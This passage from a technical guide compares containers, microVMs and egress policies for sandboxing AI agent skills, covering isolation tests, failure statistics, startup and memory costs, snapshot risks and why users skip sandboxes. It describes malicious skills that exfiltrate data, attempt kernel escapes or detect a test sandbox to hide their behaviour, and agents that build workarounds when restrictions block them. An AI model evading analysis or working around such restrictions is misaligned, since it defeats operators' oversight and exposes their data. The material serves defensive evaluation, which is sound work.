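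A bare sandbox can also make a skill more dangerous. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports on seven skills that tried to use Homebrew, a program installer common on Macs, in a fresh Linux container. In one case the installation failed, and the agent downloaded and ran code from the internet instead. Missing programs can therefore cause tests to understate or overstate a skill's danger.

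**Model refusals** are another source of error. When Zhuang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, it blocked or refused 56 of the 91 attacks. A tester who recorded only that no harm occurred would have credited the sandbox for attacks that the model had stopped, and the same sandbox would look much worse with a less careful model. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring safety, awareness of the attack and task completion separately, since an agent can stay safe by refusing the whole task.

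To test the boundary without the model, the tester can record the commands from the unsandboxed run and replay them in the other four set-ups. However, recorded commands stay the same when something fails, whereas a live agent often changes its approach. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that agents commonly built their own workarounds when blocked. Live runs are therefore better for finding gaps in the policy, though replay is better for comparing the boundaries.

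**A skill may behave well because it has detected a test.** It might check for an empty home folder, a computer that started seconds ago or the files that Docker leaves in a container. Wang and colleagues warn that such skills can evade analysis in a sandbox. If a skill attacks only outside the sandbox, the test doesn't show how well the sandbox would contain the attack. A more realistic sandbox, with old files and a browsing history, may trigger it. If an operator always uses the sandbox, a skill that doesn't attack there is harmless for now, but it may start attacking after an update.

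All three errors come from treating the absence of harm as proof of protection. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when judging whether a skill is malicious. A refusal or a failed dependency does not show what the skill would have done, and one run without malicious behaviour does not show that the skill is harmless.

### Policies that break ordinary skills

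A sandbox policy can also be so strict that ordinary tasks fail. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, every model's completion rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something the task required. The researchers identified these by running a known solution under the policy before attributing any failure to an agent. A tester can check skills the same way. If the ordinary invoice-reader cannot finish even when a person runs each command by hand, the policy needs changing and the model is not at fault.

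The check that a job is finished can also be wrong. In one task, agents had to build a database tool. The strict policy let them write only to certain folders, so they built it in one of those, but the original check looked elsewhere and failed all 36 runs. After the researchers corrected the check, 80.6% of the runs passed. For invoice-reader, the check should look for the right totals and accept the spreadsheet in any folder the policy allows.

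### An invented test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 75 malicious skills and runs each one without a sandbox. The model refuses 11 and another 4 never start their attack, which leaves 60. Two of these carry a published kernel exploit, and the tester has deliberately not installed the fix on the test machine. At least one set-up should then fail, which would confirm that the test can detect an escape. Each of the 60 skills has an ordinary counterpart.

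The tester runs every skill once in each set-up and counts only the worst result.

| Set-up (invented results) | Host harmed | Only shared data lost | Attack tried, no harm | Invalid run | Ordinary skills that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 38 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 58 of 60 |
| Container, open network | 2 | 31 | 24 | 3 | 57 of 60 |
| MicroVM, open network | 0 | 31 | 26 | 3 | 56 of 60 |
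| Container, egress policy | 2 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 49 of 60 |
| MicroVM, egress policy | 0 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 48 of 60 |

Adding the egress policy to the open container reduced harmful runs from 33 to 6. Replacing that container with a microVM under the same policy removed 2 more, both kernel exploits, leaving 4. Comparing only the open container with the restricted microVM could therefore lead someone to credit the virtual machine with the whole reduction of 29.

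Those two cases could still matter more than the other 27, because an escape exposes everything on the host. But the tester chose how many to include, so their number doesn't show how common such attacks are.

In the four remaining cases under the policy, the skills sent data to an address that their ordinary task also needed, and the microVM made no difference.

The policy also stopped eight ordinary skills from finishing in each sandbox. Suppose five tried to download libraries during the run and three needed a second web service. The tester can move the downloads to the install step and decide whether to allow the extra services. The tester has to rerun the malicious skills after any change to the policy, because a newly allowed address gives them another place to send data. On each network setting, one fewer ordinary skill finished in the microVM than in the container, which could easily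 be chance.

### What zero failures proves

No skill harmed the host in the restricted microVM, but a clean result does not prove that the risk is zero. Suppose each run has the same chance p of failing. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
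For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n
```

With 60 clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5%. With 300, the bound falls to 1%.

Invalid runs do not count towards n, so the invented test has 56 usable runs for the restricted microVM and an upper bound of just over 5%. Most of the skills behind that figure attempted ordinary theft, and only two tried to break through the kernel. For those two, the shortcut 3/n does not work, and the full formula gives an upper bound of 78%. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about escapes, although it is reasonable evidence about common attacks.

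The runs must also be independent. Running one skill 300 times measures how reliably the sandbox stops that skill, but gives little evidence about others. Near-copies cause the same problem. Running all 703 registry skills in MalSkillBench would amount to far fewer than 703 independent tests, because most come from the same two accounts.

Even a large, varied sample of attacks does not cover an attacker who adapts, because the bound describes the average result for attacks like those in the test. A sandbox that lets through one attack in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing 300 random runs. An attacker who can buy or download the same sandbox can keep trying attacks until one works, and then use it every time. Escape trials, in which a capable agent spends hours attacking the boundary, are better evidence about such an attacker.

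### Published comparisons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the same skills in both a container and a microVM under the same egress policy. Ghosh tested Tracekit Box's own rules, without a container for comparison. Other studies run skills in a sandbox to find out whether the skills are malicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) ran all its suspect skills in one Docker-based environment. Truong-Le and colleagues also used Docker and told their agent to skip harmful actions, so their runs could not test the sandbox boundary.

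Gao and colleagues come closest. They kept the agents in containers and changed only the control on outgoing traffic. They tested the pairs in which the attack sends something out and an agent had attempted it without a defence. Every attempted attack got through with no control, and 75% did with a fixed list of allowed addresses. Their own system, which also checks who should receive each message, what it contains and how much the skill has already sent, blocked every attack and caused no ordinary run to fail.

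The 75% figure does not predict how often real attacks would succeed, because it depends on the attacks tested. Many of those used addresses that the list already allowed. Still, a microVM would probably have made little difference to these attacks, because their traffic would have passed through the same control and reached the same addresses.

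## Measuring the cost in time, memory and convenience

To compare the overhead of the container and the microVM, the operator reruns the ordinary skills from the isolation test in each, under the same egress policy, and this time records how long each run takes and how much memory it uses.

### What to measure

Many published figures cover only sandbox startup, which is a small part of the user's wait. A fuller test measures six quantities, including the time to start from a snapshot, a saved sandbox state from which copies can start quickly.

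| Quantity | How to measure it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Time from the command to the script's first output, with no sandbox running beforehand | Stopping the clock when the guest's kernel has booted but Python has not |
| Start from a snapshot | The same, beginning from the saved state | Leaving out the time to fetch the snapshot from another machine |
| Memory per sandbox | Peak use on the host, including the guest's kernel and the VMM | Reading the figure from inside the guest |
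| Processor, file and network overhead | The same job with and without the sandbox | Testing only one of the three |
| Sandboxes per machine | Adding sandboxes until tasks fail or slow down | Dividing the machine's memory by what an idle sandbox uses |
| Total task time | Time from the user's request to the finished spreadsheet | Leaving out the model's time, or the runs that failed |

Linux can track the memory of any group of processes through a feature called control groups. If the operator puts the container in one group and the VMM in another, the same command gives the peak for each, in bytes:

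```
cat /sys/fs/cgroup/<group>/memory.peak
```

### Medians, slow runs and identical work

Suppose that 95 of 100 starts take 0.2 seconds and the other five take 4 seconds. The median, or middle value, is 0.2 seconds, which does not reflect the slow starts. The 99th percentile, the time that 99% of starts stay within, is 4 seconds. A task that starts 40 sandboxes has an 87% chance of at least one slow start (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The operator should report the median together with the 95th or 99th percentile. Estimating the 99th percentile takes several hundred runs, because with only 20 runs, the slowest 1% is less than one run.

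The work must also be identical in each sandbox, which is hard to arrange with a live model. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent do the same programming task three times. It found a different solution each time, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Someone who timed one live run in a container and one in a microVM could mistake such a difference for the effect of the sandbox.

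Replaying recorded commands, as in the isolation test, avoids this. The disk cache should also start in the same state for each run, because a second run often reads from memory what the first had to read from disk.

### Start-up times since 2020

In 2020 Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could boot a microVM in about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, and start up to 150 a second on one host. Vendors still repeat these figures, but the tests used a small guest on the hardware of the time. The boot time was also measured only until the guest's first program started, so it excludes the time a Python script needs to load its libraries.

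Newer figures vary widely. Unikraft, which sells a competing product based on a modified Firecracker, reports that a full guest takes at least 330 milliseconds to start on plain Firecracker, while its own product takes under 10. AWS (2026) advertises "near-instant" launches for Lambda MicroVMs, its new service for running AI-generated code, but that description is too vague to compare with measured times.

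In *Shielded but Lightweight*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed Kata Containers and Docker on the same small ARM board in preliminary work for their own design. Kata took 60 milliseconds longer than Docker to create a container. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, timed a command that only prints a word. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker.

| What started | Time | Who reported it |
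|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, small guest, 2020 | 125 ms | Its developers |
| Firecracker, full guest | 330 ms or more | Unikraft, a competitor |
| Kata container | 446 ms | Song and colleagues |
| Docker container, same board as Kata | 386 ms | Song and colleagues |
| Docker, one printed word | about 260 ms | Wang and Zheng, Sandlock's developers |
| Sandlock, one printed word | about 6 ms | Wang and Zheng, Sandlock's developers |

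These times come from different machines and tests, so only the Kata and Docker pair and the Sandlock and Docker pair can be compared directly. Wang and Zheng's paper also lists about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but their experiments covered only plain Linux, Sandlock and Docker.

The Kata result suggests that a virtual machine adds little to what a container already needs. Sandlock starts faster than both because it doesn't create a virtual machine or a container image, but its isolation is weaker.

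Containers can also start slowly. Zheng and colleagues ran 144 programming tasks in Podman, a tool similar to Docker, and found that preparing the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, or at least roughly two minutes per task. Most of that time went to adjusting file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB. An operator with the same problem would save far more time with a smaller image than with a faster VMM.

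### What a snapshot saves

Booting the kernel often takes less time than the rest of a cold start. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, a 2021 paper, notes that loading code, filling caches and opening connections tend to take most of the time on services such as Amazon's Lambda. A microVM restored from a snapshot of the guest's memory can skip that work.

According to Brooker (2022), a platform can take a microVM snapshot after the guest boots, after a language runtime such as Python starts, or after the customer's own code has initialised. A later snapshot saves more startup time, but it suits fewer tasks and contains more state that every copy will share.

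Container platforms can also save startup time by forking a running process, which makes a copy that shares the original's memory until either process changes it. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that this does not work for whole microVMs because each needs its own virtual processors, devices and records in the host's kernel. Restoring a snapshot therefore remains the main way to avoid a cold start for a microVM.

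The measured time to restore a microVM from a snapshot depends on when timing stops. An older version of Firecracker's *snapshot support* document sets a target of under 8 milliseconds on Intel processors for a guest with two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the time until the agent inside responded, which was 425 milliseconds for a self-hosted copy of e2b, which uses Firecracker, and 644 milliseconds for CubeSandbox, another microVM product. In e2b, waiting for the agent's response took 61% of the time and restarting a helper program took another 24%, leaving about 64 milliseconds for everything else.

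Saving the state took even longer, 1,072 milliseconds in e2b and 840 in CubeSandbox. This delay matters for an agent that saves its state after every step so it can go back and try another approach, but it is negligible for an operator who saves one image and reuses it for weeks.

DeltaBox, the team's own system, restores an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. It does this inside the running microVM by switching back to an earlier layer of files and forking a saved process. This is useful for undoing an agent's mistakes, but it depends on the guest's kernel. If a malicious skill had taken over that kernel, the operator would still have to delete the whole microVM.

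### Readie and the cost of loading libraries

A new sandbox for `read_invoices.py` also has to load a PDF library and a spreadsheet library. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured load times for three large Python libraries. Loading one from disk took 1.0–2.8 seconds even when Python had already compiled it, while restoring a snapshot with the library in memory took 0.29–0.42 seconds. The paper's sandboxes are gVisor containers, so these times do not apply directly to microVMs.

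A platform that runs code from many agents can't know in advance which libraries a script will need. One snapshot with every common library would be slow to restore, and a separate snapshot for every combination would fill the disk. Readie keeps a few dozen snapshots, each with a different set of libraries. When a script arrives, Readie reads its import statements and picks the snapshot with the lowest expected start time:

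```
start time = 0.32 s
           + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB
           + time to load the libraries the snapshot lacks
```

Suppose a library takes up 50 MB and needs 1 second to load from disk. Adding it to a snapshot delays every script that uses the snapshot by about 0.16 seconds, but saves 1 second for each script that needs the library. This saves time overall if more than about 16% of those scripts need it. Readie makes this kind of calculation for thousands of past scripts and repeatedly adds the snapshot that saves the most time, until it reaches a storage limit.

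The researchers compared four methods on 1,535 test scripts, with the same 15 GB storage limit for each.

| Method | Total start-up time | Start-up and running |
|---|---|---|
| Install the libraries for each script | 7.31 h | 9.85 h |
| One large image with common libraries | 2.07 h | 4.73 h |
| One snapshot for each combination of libraries | 0.98 h | 3.88 h |
| Readie | 0.33 h | 2.96 h |

Readie started up in a third of the time the next best method took, but its total time was only about a quarter shorter because the scripts still had to run. On three sets of agent tasks, it made start-up 9.1 times faster and the whole job 1.3 times faster. One set, made up of very short scripts, finished 13 times faster, while the other two finished about 1.2 times faster.

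Readie's start-up times rose on scripts from a source its planning had not covered, especially in the slowest runs. The mean rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds, and the 95th percentile rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds.

### What a snapshot can expose or repeat

A snapshot saves the contents of memory to a file. A key in memory that would otherwise disappear when the sandbox closes then stays on disk, and every sandbox restored from the snapshot receives it.

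Copies can also generate the same random numbers when they should differ. A program generates an encryption key from a hidden internal state, so two copies with the same state may generate the same key. An attacker who controls one sandbox could then work out the other's key. *#snapsafety*, a FOSDEM talk, explains that Linux can now refresh its kernel's random-number generator in each copy, but that programs with their own generators may still produce the same numbers in different copies.

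AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers to create IDs, keys and random values only after a copy has started. AWS also supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and warns that programs may have to reopen network connections that existed when the platform took the snapshot.

The copies' memory layout is a further weakness. Operating systems normally place the parts of a program at random addresses to make them harder for an exploit to find. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots*, also from 2021, points out that copies of one snapshot can share a layout, so an attacker who learns it from one copy can exploit the others more easily. The paper suggests making a new snapshot periodically.

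Restoring a snapshot does not undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox. If an agent pays a supplier and the operator then restores an earlier state, the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible tool calls. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call has the same meaning as a logged one, the agent receives the old response instead of paying again. If the amount or recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. This protection depends on the model comparing the calls correctly.

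For invoice-reader, the right time to take a snapshot is at the end of the install step, before any invoice or key enters the sandbox. A disk image with the libraries already installed is probably enough, though, because a memory snapshot would save perhaps a second or two on a job that runs once a month.

### Slower files, networks and processors

After start-up, the overhead depends on what the skill does. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents that a healthcare company runs in production and the move to gVisor. Maiti puts gVisor's overhead at roughly 2–5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20–40% for sequential file reads. The agents wait 500–3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so their users would hardly notice this overhead, but users of a skill that searched a million files would.

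Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that handles many small requests. Sandlock matched the speed of plain Linux, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed, and its 99th percentile response time was about three times as long. In another test, two programs exchanged short messages. Docker matched plain Linux at about 20 microseconds per round trip, while Sandlock took 55 because its supervisor checked each message. A vendor could make either product look better by publishing only one of the two results.

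Song and colleagues found that Kata had the lowest web-server throughput of the systems they compared at almost every file size. In a test where many processes send one another messages, a Kata-based system took about 30% longer than runc. However, runc took about 70% longer than Docker in the same test, although Docker normally uses runc to start its containers. Something else in the set-up must have differed, so the 30% figure may not be reliable either.

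### How much start-up adds to a task

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls and the model takes 2 seconds before each one. Using Firecracker's 2020 boot time and ignoring the time the tools themselves take:

```
Model time:          40 × 2 s     = 80 s
One boot per call:   40 × 0.125 s = 5 s      5 / 80     ≈ 6%
One boot per task:    1 × 0.125 s = 0.125 s  0.125 / 80 ≈ 0.2%
```

The slower start-up times from this year's studies give higher results.

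| Start-up time | A new sandbox for every call | One sandbox for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms (Firecracker, 2020) | 5.0 s, or 6% | 0.2% |
| 386 ms (Docker on the ARM board) | 15.4 s, or 19% | 0.5% |
| 425 ms (e2b, from a snapshot) | 17.0 s, or 21% | 0.5% |
| 446 ms (Kata on the ARM board) | 17.8 s, or 22% | 0.6% |

The number of sandboxes affects the task's running time much more than their type. On the ARM board, changing from Docker to Kata would add 2.4 seconds to the task if every call had a new sandbox. Keeping one Kata sandbox for the whole task would save more than 17 seconds. This is also reasonable for security as long as the task uses only one skill and the operator deletes the sandbox afterwards.

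The 6% depends on how fast the model responds. If each response took only half a second, the same boots would add 25%. Real tools also take time to run, which lowers the percentage. Shell commands in the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured averaged 4–6 seconds. Adding 5 seconds for each of the 40 calls would bring the task to 280 seconds, and the boots would add less than 2%.

Slower file access can delay a task more than booting does. If a task spent 60 seconds reading files and the sandbox made this 20–40% slower, the user would wait another 12–24 seconds, far longer than for all 40 boots.

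Nested virtualisation, in which a microVM runs inside a virtual server, is another exception. When the microVM needs its VMM, the processor first switches to the outer machine's virtualisation software, which then passes control to the VMM. One disk or network request can cause several such switches. The delay depends on the processor and the cloud provider, so an operator who rents a virtual server should time the skill on that server before committing to microVMs.

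### How many guests fit in 60 GiB

Now suppose a server has 60 GiB of free memory and each guest gets 512 MiB:

```
60 GiB             = 61,440 MiB
61,440 / 512       = 120 guests
120 × 5 MiB        = 600 MiB of VMM overhead
61,440 / (512 + 5) ≈ 118 guests
```

The VMM's 5 MiB therefore reduces the number of microVMs that fit from 120 to 118. The guest's memory size matters far more, since only about 60 would fit with the 1 GB in invoice-reader's policy.

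A coding agent may need much more than that, but only briefly. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Code used about 185 MB while waiting for the model. In the heaviest tasks, its tools raised this to 2–4 GB for a second or two at a time. If the operator sized every guest for a 4 GiB peak, only 15 would fit, and most of their memory would be idle. At 185 MB each, nearly 350 would fit, but only until several needed more memory at once. The processor was rarely the limit, since average use stayed below 15% of one core.

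Containers return memory to the host more readily than microVMs do, a difference the 5 MiB figure does not measure. When a program in a container exits, the host's kernel reclaims the program's private memory. In a microVM, the guest's kernel marks the memory as free, but the host often keeps it reserved for the guest. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) traces part of the problem to the way the guest mixes short-lived and long-lived data in the same 2 MB blocks, so that few blocks become completely free.

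Tide gives each tool its own blocks, and the guest reports to Firecracker when the tool has finished. Across six tasks, this meant the host had to supply 34–45% less memory on top of what the sandbox held at the start, depending on the agent program. The agent programs took 1–5% longer. These results come from replaying only one recorded run of each task for each agent program, so the savings could be quite different elsewhere.

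An operator can also delete idle sandboxes and recreate them when the agent needs them. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping them. Keeping the sandbox was faster with one agent because nothing had to restart, but with 20 agents the idle sandboxes used so much memory that the advantage disappeared.

One system keeps sandboxes while memory is plentiful and deletes idle ones when memory runs short. It also delays tools that it predicts will need a lot of memory. In bursts with memory oversubscribed up to 8.6 times, every task finished, and the work ran up to 5.5 times faster than without such management. The system worked with both Docker and Firecracker. It cannot delete a sandbox if the agent still needs something held in a running process there, such as an open shell.

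None of this matters much for one person running invoice-reader, who needs a single guest for a few seconds. A company that hosts thousands of agents should test with as many sandboxes as it plans to run, because testing only one would not reveal the memory shortage.

### Why people leave a sandbox unused

Most people do not complain that sandboxes are slow. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. The 33 who had used one could name several difficulties.

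| Difficulty | People who named it, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, logins and preferences again | 8 |
| Getting ports and network access to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |

Six of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 11 knew of no good option, so better products alone would not reach everyone.

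Prasakis recruited people for the informal survey from a professional network, a start-up community and a university course. A third of the agent users worked in security, so use among ordinary developers is probably lower than the survey's 38%. The sample is also too small to rank the difficulties with confidence.

Prasakis then turned the three most common kinds of difficulty into 23 tests and tried them on five microVM sandboxes for Macs. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the job. One test was to paste an image from the laptop into Claude Code, and another was to check whether an installed package was still there after a restart.

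| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Network (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built SideKernel, wrote the tests and ran them alone, and acknowledges that this may cause bias. Fixing the pass criteria in advance reduced that risk, but the choice of tests could still favour SideKernel. The tests record whether a feature exists, not how easy it is to use, and each counts equally. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes have the same total, but SideKernel cannot restrict traffic to a list of addresses chosen by the user, a feature that matters much more for Invoice-reader than a shared clipboard does.

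Some of the features that earn points for convenience also weaken the boundary between the sandbox and the host. SideKernel lets the agent write to the current folder from the start and automatically makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the laptop. Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use such a port to offer a harmful service to the host.

A sandbox protects only the runs that use it. Running a skill directly on the laptop works at once, and the user sees no sign of the risk. In a hypothetical example, one sandbox stops 99% of attacks but people use it for only 40% of their runs, while another stops 90% and people use it for 90% of their runs. If attacks are equally likely in every run, the first stops about 40% of all attacks and the second 81%. A small inconvenience can therefore cancel a large technical advantage if it leads people to skip the sandbox.

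The operator can measure inconvenience by counting the extra steps in each run. Prasakis calls one or two extra steps "frictionless" and uses "friction" for three or more. Following the invoice-reader policy by hand takes at least four steps: copying the PDFs in, starting the microVM, copying the spreadsheet out and deleting the microVM. A short script can do all four with one command without loosening the policy.

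After a month, the operator can compare the agent program's log with the sandbox's log. Any invoice-reader run that appears only in the agent program's log happened outside the sandbox.
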